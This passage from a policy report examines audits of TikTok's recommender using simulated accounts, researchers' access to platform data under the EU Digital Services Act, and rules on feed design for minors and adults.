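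This comparison works even if the accounts imitate people imperfectly, because any oddity in GPT-4o's behaviour affects every version of a persona. Realism matters more for claims about what real users see. The prompt nudged the model to act on at least one post in five, which few people do. *PersonaAct* (2026) trains its simulated users on interviews, video frames and sound to make them more realistic, but it has results for only two personas.

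In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run 68 TikTok accounts with American internet addresses. In September 2025, accounts interested in one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, and TikTok treated left and right about equally. In January 2026, four accounts that watched both sides received mostly left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8.

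This apparent reversal of the 2024 result may reflect the many differences between the two audits. Ibrahim and colleagues used phones during a campaign, while Pecher and colleagues used the website after a change of government. Pecher and colleagues also probably used too few accounts, four per side, to rule out a skew as large as the one found in 2024. TikTok's algorithm may also have changed, or Americans may have been posting more videos against the party in power.

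### Labelling errors

Language models have made labelling very cheap. Saffari and Pierri collected 36,971 TikTok videos in France, Italy and Sweden and paid about $50 to have models label a sample of them. They first compared four models' labels with those of native speakers on 300 videos. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42, which is mediocre. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.

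Classification errors can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose a model catches 70% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of the videos in one group and 10% in another are harmful, the model will flag about 13% and 16%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, and the test needs about 2,160 independent videos per group, five times as many as it would without these errors.

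Gemini's labelling errors can also change how countries rank. In the raw figures, accounts registered as 40-year-olds met the most harmful content in Italy. After Saffari and Pierri corrected for the errors in each country, France ranked first with about 49%, ahead of Italy with 38%. Italy still ranked first at the younger ages. Gemini also refused to label about 1% of the videos, often ones with nudity, so the audit undercounts some of the most explicit material. Much of what the audit counts as harmful is sexually suggestive content, which TikTok allows for adults.

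Pecher and colleagues report that their model identified videos' political stances correctly 94% of the time, but they had found the test videos by searching for phrases typical of each side. An ordinary feed contains more jokes, fragments and mixed messages, so testers should validate their model on a random sample from the feeds they are auditing. They should also publish its error rates for each group they compare.

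### Bans and findings that expire

Platforms try to detect bots because spammers and propagandists use them, but this also catches auditors' accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team gave up. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration, but stricter bot detection ended their study on 11 November 2024. Bans also bias the results if they affect one group of accounts more than others. The 15 later bans mostly affected accounts that watched videos but never liked or followed anything, so testers should report losses separately for each group.

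Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, mainly one that Boeker and Urman had done more than three years before. The work took about nine person-months. One team's code was no longer online and another's was incomplete. TikTok's web pages had changed, advertisements now made up about a quarter of the feed, and the original bots had followed a sports event that had long since ended.

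Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but viewing time did in the new audit. Perhaps TikTok changed its algorithm, but the missing follows on the website could also explain the difference. Feeds in different countries had almost nothing in common by a strict measure of shared hashtags, but were about 65% similar by a looser one, compared with 80 to 90% for accounts within the United States.

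A single audit is therefore a poor basis for a rule that will last ten years or for checking whether a platform has kept a promise. A regulator would do better to repeat the audit every month with the same accounts, scripts and labelling rules, much as statisticians price the same basket of goods to measure inflation. It would have to update the topics and repair the software, but a sudden jump in the results after a known change to the algorithm would be far more informative than a comparison of two unrelated studies done years apart.

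### Legal risk to testers

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid automated accounts and scraping, so a tester who uses them may be breaking a contract. The company can close the accounts and may be able to sue. Collecting data through real volunteers' browsers is also risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from people who had agreed to share them.

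American researchers have some protection from prosecution because a court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under the federal computer-hacking law. Morosini and colleagues cite the case as allowing researchers to violate those terms, but that reading is too broad, because the ruling didn't stop platforms from banning researchers or suing them for breach of contract. The team also took advice from a law clinic and never let its accounts post anything.

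In the EU, Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data for research on systemic risks. Pecher and colleagues interpret the article as permitting automated accounts that breach TikTok's terms. Their reading is reasonable for collecting public videos, but the article doesn't mention accounts with invented names and ages. The article also covers risks in the EU, whereas the study's accounts had American addresses and its strongest results concerned American politics. A European team relying on Article 40(12) should study European feeds and record in advance which systemic risk it is investigating.

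Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt legitimate research from bot bans. But a platform with a list of exempt accounts could show them a cleaner feed. The regulator could hold the list instead. If the platform banned an account and the regulator confirmed that it belonged to a registered audit, the regulator would require the platform to restore the account and drop any claim against its owner. The platform would then learn about a test account only after banning it, and the testers could replace that account with a new one.

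## Getting internal platform data to researchers

A test account can show what TikTok recommends to an invented 13-year-old, but not how many real 13-year-olds received the same videos or were still watching at 2 a.m. TikTok has those records. Researchers have been able to apply for them under EU law since October 2025, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

### Questions only the platform's records can answer

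| Question | Records needed | Why outside tests fall short |
|---|---|---|
| How many Italian 14-year-olds saw over 50 diet videos last month? | Viewing histories, with users' ages | Test accounts show what the feed can do, not how often it does it to real people |
| Did a new ranking weight keep teenagers scrolling later at night? | Results of the company's own experiments | Testers can't change the platform's ranking for a random group of its users |
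| How did the ranking change in the week before an election? | Dated changes and old weights | Nobody can test a feed that no longer exists |
| Did a limit on repetitive videos work? | What users saw before and after | Testers usually learn of the limit after it starts |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the procedure for researchers to access non-public data, gives individual viewing histories, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests as examples of what they may request. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a feature and compares them with the rest. Old ranking weights are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended.

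The A/B tests may be the most valuable item. Existing trials are too small to detect an average shift of 0.02 standard deviations, even though a shift that small can reflect serious harm to a few users. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each group, or about 39,000 for a shift of 0.02. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 people in total. A large platform could put 39,000 people in each group of an ordinary product test.

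Companies mostly measure what matters to the business, so few of their product tests are likely to include a depression score. Researchers can't order a new experiment, because a platform may object to a request for data that don't exist. They would often have to rely on indirect signs of harm, such as late-night use or repeated taps on "not interested".

### Access by permission

For most of the past two decades, researchers got whatever data the companies chose to give them. Many relied on APIs, interfaces that let software request data in bulk. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) write in *Open Sesame?* that access often depended on knowing someone inside a company or having the money to buy data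 from opaque brokers.

The 2020 election experiments also needed Meta's consent. That doesn't make their results wrong, but a company that can refuse a study influences which questions researchers can study, and it will probably refuse most often when it expects an embarrassing answer.

### Public data under Article 40(12)

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two legal routes to data they previously needed a platform's permission to use. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to a very large platform for public data, such as politicians' posts, and the platform decides whether they qualify. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator for non-public data, and if the regulator approves the request, it orders the platform to provide the data. Only the second route requires applicants to belong to a research institution, according to European Commission guidance (2025).

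Getting public data has become easier. Klinger and colleagues collected company disclosures showing that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. Researchers who reported their own experiences waited an average of 69 days for X and 32 for TikTok, though these averages are based on only 17 and 13 applications.

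Accepted applicants may still receive incomplete data. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) used test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts on TikTok and Instagram around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The researchers then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools and could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

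The Instagram figure reflects a rule that covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers. According to the paper's own dates, Meta had lowered the threshold to 1,000 two months before the Instagram test began, although a higher threshold may still have applied to downloads. A threshold of 1,000 would have excluded 11% of the posts. The threshold has been 100 since November 2025, which would exclude about 2%. The worst gap has probably closed, at least on this measure.

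Other gaps are harder to fix. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available, and many of those had more than 100,000 plays. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that no longer appears in its research tool. A study of harmful videos therefore loses the ones that moderators removed for being harmful. The tools also leave out much of the information that platforms attach to posts. Judging by the names of the missing fields, this information includes fact-checking labels and signs that a platform had limited a post's spread.

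On 24 October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Bekavac and Mayer, the Commission objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The findings don't concern non-public data (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). By May 2026, the Commission had also accepted commitments from AliExpress on public data and fined X, partly over researchers' access.

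### Applying for non-public data

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires applicants to begin by checking whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, decides most applications because most very large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

The researcher next looks at the platform's data catalogue, a public description of the data it holds, and writes a proposal. The researcher must explain which data the project needs and why, who is funding it, and how the team will protect any personal information. If the same data are available elsewhere, the researcher must also explain why the project can't use that source. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

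The team submits everything through the Commission's online portal, either to the regulator in its own country or to the one in the platform's. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision, though the team's own regulator can give a preliminary view. If the application is approved, the deciding regulator grants the team vetted researcher status for that project and sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying what it must provide, in what form and by what date.

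The platform can't refuse outright, but it may ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. If it dislikes the regulator's answer, it may propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline mediation and isn't bound by the result.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
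| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Regulator | 15 days |
| Propose mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Platform and regulator | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Platform and regulator | 40 working days |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, the process takes 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, before the platform hands over any data. A court case could add more. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that if a platform thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data, it may need to challenge the request in Ireland as soon as it arrives. Article 40(4) therefore suits research on past events better than monitoring an ongoing election.

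Researchers whose applications succeed should get better terms than users of the public tools. The platform has to supply codebooks, changelogs and anything else they need to understand the data. It can't restrict their use of standard analytical software or require them to delete records unless the reasoned request provides for it. The regulator can end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

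### A rejected request

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok might have helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to retrieve, and for non-public data such as reported content, reshares outside TikTok and internal moderation guidelines.

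Goanta and Iamnitchi's team sent the application to the Dutch regulator, and Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán rejected it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. Their paper, *If at first you don't succeed*, describes how the team failed five of the seven conditions.

| Condition | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Belong to a research organisation | Failed | The proof was not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
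| Be independent of commercial interests | Failed | Too little detail |
| Disclose the project's funding | Apparently met | |
| Protect the data | Failed | Not enough proof, though the plans followed standards from the team's successful grant applications |
| Request only necessary data, for a necessary period | Failed | Too little justification |
| Study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them | Apparently met | |
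| Publish the results free of charge | Failed | Unclear what the team would publish, given data protection concerns |

Two conditions are marked "apparently met" because the team did not list them among the failures. If they were met, the regulator accepted paid political content on TikTok as a proper subject and rejected the application over its evidence and safeguards.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was an administrative procedure under Irish law, and a company could challenge the outcome in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team drawn from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi also regret applying before regulators had explained their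 requirements. MLex reported the Irish regulator's guidance on 20 February, the day after the rejection.

The team is too hard on itself. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work, and if they couldn't meet the standard, few first-time applicants would. Applicants also shouldn't have to wait 80 working days to learn that an employment document needs translating. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) had already concluded from an earlier trial of the process that researchers need a way to update their applications. A regulator could check the paperwork within ten working days and let applicants correct it, leaving the rest of the period for the difficult questions about privacy and proportionality.

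### Applications and approvals so far

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applications covered risks including illegal content, opaque advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained data, but that a Commission official said regulators were getting closer to granting access.

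On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that no applications had yet been approved. By then, the standard 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications in the May count, so each had either failed or overrun. Weller said regulators go through several rounds with applicants before they consider approval. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises her talk.

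Researchers struggle to get internal platform data partly because they must specify data they have never seen. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting stalemate, in which platforms expect precise requests from people who can't know what the platforms hold. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear that precise requests will miss risks nobody has noticed yet.

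Data catalogues should help with this, but few platforms have published useful ones. Klinger and colleagues single out the pornography site XNXX as a good, if incomplete, example and Meta as a bad one. The Commission's rules don't limit researchers to what is in the catalogue. A regulator could go further and accept a broader description of the data whenever the catalogue lacks the detail researchers need to write a precise one. This would also give platforms a reason to write better catalogues.

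Funding can also hold up an application. Applicants must disclose who is funding the project, so they need to have the money or at least have applied for it, but funders usually want to know that the data will be available before they commit. A funder could avoid this problem by paying for the application first and releasing the rest of the grant only if the regulator approves it.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

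A viewing history can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation. Removing the user's name may not be enough, because two people rarely watch the same few hundred videos. Academic access has also been misused before. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app.

Platforms have argued that researchers can't be trusted with such sensitive data. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. That inconsistency doesn't make viewing histories safe to share. How much protection the data needs depends on the research question. To find out whether diet videos reach more 14-year-olds than 18-year-olds, a researcher needs only a table of counts with very small groups removed. To find out whether one such video leads to more, the researcher needs individual histories and should analyse them in a secure computing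 environment.

The Commission's rules let the regulator require such an environment, with personal logins, a record of who accessed what, and enough computing power for the project. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* suggests TikTok's own environment, along with Dropbox. A company-run environment may be adequate for routine work, but it may also let the company watch what its critics are doing. An independent organisation can run the environment instead, and regulators should prefer that for individual users' histories.

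Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold data than privacy is. According to the preamble to the Commission's rules, commercial considerations should lead to tighter conditions on access, not to automatic refusal. Delaying access can also protect a secret with little loss to research. Ranking weights from two years ago are much less useful to a competitor than today's, but the delay makes them only slightly less useful to someone studying an election held at that time. Data that could compromise security needs more caution, especially spam-filter thresholds. When a platform objects, the regulator has to weigh how likely and severe the harm would be and how far the safeguards already reduce it.

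Secrecy also makes research harder to check, because if only one team can see the data, nobody else can catch its mistakes. The regulator could let a second vetted team rerun the analysis in the same environment before publication. Even then, neither team would know whether the platform had left something out of the data. They could find out by running a few test accounts during the study period, recording the videos they were shown, and looking for those videos in the platform's records.

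### Britain and the United States

Britain has the legal power to create an access scheme but hasn't built one. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarises three routes that an expert taskforce recommended on 9 September 2026. The taskforce recommended clearer guidance on scraping public pages, standard ways for users to donate their own data, and an independent intermediary between researchers and platforms. The intermediary could accredit researchers and arrange secure access to data that scraping and donation can't provide.

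The intermediary is the most promising of the three for studying recommenders, because only the platforms hold the results of their own experiments. It could also avoid some of the Dutch team's problems. If one body accredited researchers and ran the secure environment, each project wouldn't have to prove its security from scratch. But the government would have to settle the intermediary's funding, governance and technical design. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, expects this to take time, whereas guidance on scraping could come soon. A law to protect public-interest scrapers could follow.

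The United States has no equivalent right. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027. American academics can apply under Article 40(4) without living in the EU, but they would have to study risks to people there. The data could therefore help explain how a recommender works but couldn't show what it did in an American election.

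## Rules on feed design and user choice

Design rules change the feed directly, whereas disclosure, audits and data access affect it only once somebody acts on what they reveal. Some design rules let users switch personalisation off, and others restrict which signals a platform may use for ranking or how its app may behave. The wording of these rules matters a lot, because a company can satisfy several of them while changing very little.

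### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender "which is not based on profiling". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour, location or similar traits. Ranking posts by a user's viewing history is profiling, but listing the newest posts from accounts the user follows generally isn't.

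The article sets no standard for how good the alternative must be. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it said that people who switched off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. Someone who opens TikTok to watch bookbinding videos will find little of interest in that feed and may soon switch back.

A platform can also hide the non-profiled feed or fail to keep it on after the user chooses it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed when they reopened the apps. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed these practices in September 2026. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards the profiled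 one and honour their choice. They should also stop collecting and processing data to profile users while the non-profiled option is on. *The Interplay between the GDPR and DSA*, a summary of the 2025 draft by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that users should see both options side by side when they first use the service.

During the consultation, Meta objected that neither law requires equal presentation or an end to background profiling. The board kept both in its guidelines. Meta is right that Article 38 doesn't mention presentation, but Article 27 requires platforms to make the choice directly and easily accessible from the feed. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still side with Meta.

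Testers could check compliance with the rule on background profiling without access to the platform's internal systems. They would set up two identical accounts and use the non-profiled feed on both for a week, watching diet videos to the end on one and skipping them on the other. They would then switch both accounts back to the personalised feed. If the two feeds differed by more than chance, the platform had probably kept profiling the accounts during that week.

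There is little evidence on how many people choose a chronological feed when they have the option. About a quarter of the X users studied by Gauthier and colleagues were already using one, which X offers as a tab next to the main feed. All the participants had volunteered for a paid experiment, so the figure may not hold for X's users in general. Fewer people would probably use an option deep in a settings menu.

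The simplest chronological feeds reward whoever posts most, as critics say. If a user follows 100 accounts that post once a day and two that each post 50 times a day, those two supply half of the 200 posts. A limit of three posts per author would cut their share to 6 posts out of 106, and a platform can apply it without knowing anything about the user. Spam is also manageable when the feed contains only followed accounts, because users can unfollow spammers and Article 38 doesn't prevent the platform from filtering spam before ranking. A feed of nationally popular videos is easier to attack, since bought views can push a video up for everyone.

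Article 38 is better as a user right than as a safety measure. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed did, but a user may still reasonably want a chronological feed.

### Opt-outs that few people use

China has had a broader opt-out since March 2022. Article 17 of its recommendation rules requires companies to offer either recommendations that don't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop providing them immediately. Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags the system has attached to them, which is useful to someone who likes personalisation but wants one topic left out.

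Australia's opt-out law is still a proposal. Its drafters face the same choices that arose with Article 38, including what replaces the personalised feed and whether the opt-out lasts after the user closes the app.

Opt-outs have limited effect because few people change their settings. If a calmer feed improved a teenager's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations and 5% of teenagers chose it, the average over all teenagers would rise by only 0.005 standard deviations. The teenagers who switched might also be those who were coping best. The choice would still benefit that 5%, so low uptake is a poor reason not to offer it. But reducing a systemic risk requires making the safer feed the default.

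### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has provisionally concluded that optional tools don't do enough. The DSA never uses the term "addictive design", as Negreiro and Anaç point out, so the Commission has relied on the law's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It issued three preliminary findings on feed design in 2026.

| Finding | What the Commission objects to | Changes it wants |
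|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and adapt the recommender |
| Facebook and Instagram, 10 July | The same four features | Turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, encourage breaks better and make ranking less "engagement-oriented" |
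| TikTok, 6 November | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | Give explicit preferences more weight, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to reach and test the algorithm regularly |

In February, the European Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts people on "autopilot". It also found that TikTok had not properly considered warning signs such as how often people open the app, that its screen-time tools were easy to dismiss, and that parents needed time and skill to use its parental controls. A Commission spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok, according to *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). That figure is alarming,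 but it doesn't show how much of the time is due to the design rather than to the videos or boredom.

TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless" account of its platform, in a statement quoted by VideoWeek (2026). VideoWeek notes that other platforms and traditional publishers have copied the endless video feed, so a remedy that applied only to TikTok could send its users to a competitor's feed.

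The European Commission made a similar preliminary case against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), saying that Meta had neither properly assessed the risks of these features nor effectively reduced them. Meta replied that the Commission had ignored its Teen Accounts, which apply protections automatically and let parents block Instagram at night or limit it to 15 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive* (2026). A 15-minute limit would reduce scrolling only in homes where a parent sets it, and the Commission argues that many parents won't have the time or technical confidence to do so.

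The November finding goes further because it concerns the ranking itself. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal TikTok documents and studied some 20,000 videos with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video is harmless enough, but officials were worried about users seeing hundreds or thousands in a row.

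TikTok already tries to break up such chains by avoiding runs of similar videos, a practice it calls dispersion. But *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates. TikTok rated the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. To support the lower rating, it cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals aren't evidence that dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up.

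The Commission concludes that dispersion still leaves too much repetition. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. In a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission explains that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice to see less of something. This fits the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, in which topics often came back once the accounts resumed watching them.

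A simple scoring rule would produce that pattern. If pressing "not interested" lowers the score of every diet video by 0.3, and each diet video watched to the end raises it by 0.05, then watching six of them cancels the user's request. A platform could instead treat the request as a filter that stays in place until the user removes it.

TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The company can now examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision. Outsiders will struggle to judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

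The Commission has to prove only that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk adequately, not that the feed made any particular teenager ill. No experiment has yet shown whether teenagers would be better off without ranking by viewing time. TikTok could introduce the new ranking in a few regions first and measure how much rarer long runs of diet videos become. That would also fit the Commission's demand for regular testing.

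### Ranking by what users say they want

The November demands resemble a law the Commission had already proposed for minors. Article 10 of the KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would require recommenders to give "priority and primary weight" to what minors explicitly say they want (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*). Platforms would have to keep recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals off by default. They could not use personal data from outside the service, or suggest content that becomes risky through repetition.

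This is stricter than the ban on relying "solely" on engagement that officials described, since a token survey weight could hardly count as primary.

Some of this already exists as non-binding guidance. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals from explicit ones. The guidelines also recommend that a user's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed. Members of the European Parliament wanted to go further and ban engagement-based recommenders for minors (European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*).

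"Primary weight" is easier to evade than it looks, because the size of a weight depends on the units. Take two videos and a platform that gives the survey answer a weight of 1 and each second of viewing a weight of 0.02:

| | Predicted viewing | "Worth my time" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 50 seconds | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.20 |
| Video B | 20 seconds | 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 |

The survey has fifty times the weight of viewing time, yet viewing time determines the order of the feed. A regulator should therefore require users' explicit preferences to have the largest measured effect on the feed, regardless of the weight assigned to them.

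Companies could also replace a forbidden signal with a similar one. Completion rates, replays and pauses contain much of the same information as viewing time, so a ban that names only viewing time would achieve little. The KIDS Act's broader category avoids this problem, but platforms predict most users' survey answers, largely from behaviour, so lawmakers need to decide whether a predicted answer counts as explicit. Allowing predicted answers would be sensible if the platform shows that they match real ones, because without them it would have almost no signals for ranking most users' feeds.

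The words "by default" also allow platforms to pressure users into switching feeds. A platform could show a 16-year-old a dull feed with a bright button offering a better one. The data protection board's rule against nudging adults towards profiling would be a good model for regulating such buttons.

Better signals of what users want won't protect everyone. A girl with an eating disorder may explicitly ask for diet videos, and a system that followed her request would draw her further into harmful content. For her, Article 10's rule on repeated exposure matters more than its rule on preferences, but enforcing it would require knowing TikTok's repetition limits, which the company's risk assessment doesn't disclose.

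### Autoplay and endless scrolling

Endless feeds remove the moments when someone might decide to stop. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video platforms to design or run their services in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists Article 9's examples, including autoplay and endless feeds "without meaningful breaks", notifications that pull minors back, and rewards they lose if they don't return.

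For adults, the law is less clear. Article 25 of the DSA bans manipulative interfaces, and the EDPB's draft guidelines (2025) list infinite scrolling and autoplay as common examples of deceptive patterns that may cause addictive behaviour. However, Article 25 doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or EU consumer law, so a company can first dispute which law applies to a feature. The Commission's proposed consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, may settle this. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Before the proposal came out, Isola expected it to make companies offer effective controls for switching off autoplay and infinite scroll.

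There is some evidence that removing autoplay reduces use. In a small experiment by Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago, Netflix viewers watched less after turning it off. The effect could be smaller on TikTok, where people swipe from one short video to the next instead of choosing a series.

Break reminders are the easiest of these rules for platforms to satisfy without changing anything. Negreiro and Anaç cite an average of 137 minutes a day on TikTok, spread over about eight visits of some 17 minutes each. If a reminder appeared after an hour and the timer restarted with every visit, someone whose visits were of average length would never see it. The law should require platforms to count time over the whole day and to stop the feed for the break, with more than one tap needed to restart it. Regulators could then compare how long people keep scrolling with and without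 the break.

### Laws on children's feeds

Outside the EU, Britain, New York and California have gone furthest in regulating what recommenders may do to minors.

| Law | What it requires of the feed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act and Ofcom's children's codes | Keep pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and show less of some other harmful content | In force since July 2025 |
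| Britain's Children's Code on data protection | Keep profiling off by default for children, unless the company shows a compelling reason | In force since 2020, with a one-year transition |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed" | Signed in June 2024. It applies 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, which she proposed in September 2025 |
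| California's SB 976 | Get a parent's consent for an "addictive feed", which parental controls limit to one hour a day by default | Covers users the company knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027 it covers everyone the company hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult |
| EU KIDS Act | Rank mainly by explicit preferences and avoid addictive design | Proposed. The Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, account notes that Parliament and member states must agree |

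Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, focuses on content. Platforms that follow its codes have to recognise harmful material, but a "what I eat in a day" video may pass every check when judged on its own. The KIDS Act mostly regulates design instead. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the reason is partly legal. The EU's member states have traditionally been responsible for judging media content, while the Commission can propose common design rules under its power to regulate the single market. Design rules also work without agreement on which videos are harmful.

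The two American laws define an addictive feed broadly, as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. A feed ranked by a teenager's survey answers would probably still need a parent's consent, even though the EU wants platforms to build such feeds. The American approach is harder to evade by adjusting the ranking weights, but it gives companies less reason to improve the personalised feed, because they can offer minors a chronological one without consent and leave the personalised one unchanged.

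Children can get around any of these laws by claiming to be adults or having a parent approve everything. California's change in January will make false ages less useful, but parents can still lift the one-hour limit. TikTok has lost a court challenge to the law. Britain has also announced a social media ban for under-16s, LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The ban could leave Britain's feed rules protecting mainly 16- and 17-year-olds, along with younger children who get past it.

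Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) warns in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the KIDS Act would put services behind age gates and undermine every user's privacy. The proposal's design duties apply unless the platform has established that a user is over 18, so an adult who wants the old feed may have to prove their age. The data protection board has asked platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and not to rely on Article 28 alone to store users' ages permanently.

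Lawmakers could avoid much of the conflict by making safer design the default for everyone and letting adults change it without an age check. Many children would change it too. That seems acceptable for autoplay, where the likely harm is staying up late. An optional default would be a poor way to deal with runs of videos about self-harm, so the limit on repeating those should apply to all users.

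### Letting someone else rank the feed

A government could also leave the ranking to competing providers, so that it doesn't have to decide what a good feed looks like. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, users can choose feeds built by outsiders. The outsider's server sends an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app fetches and displays the posts. One provider might demote insults, and another might show only posts about birds.

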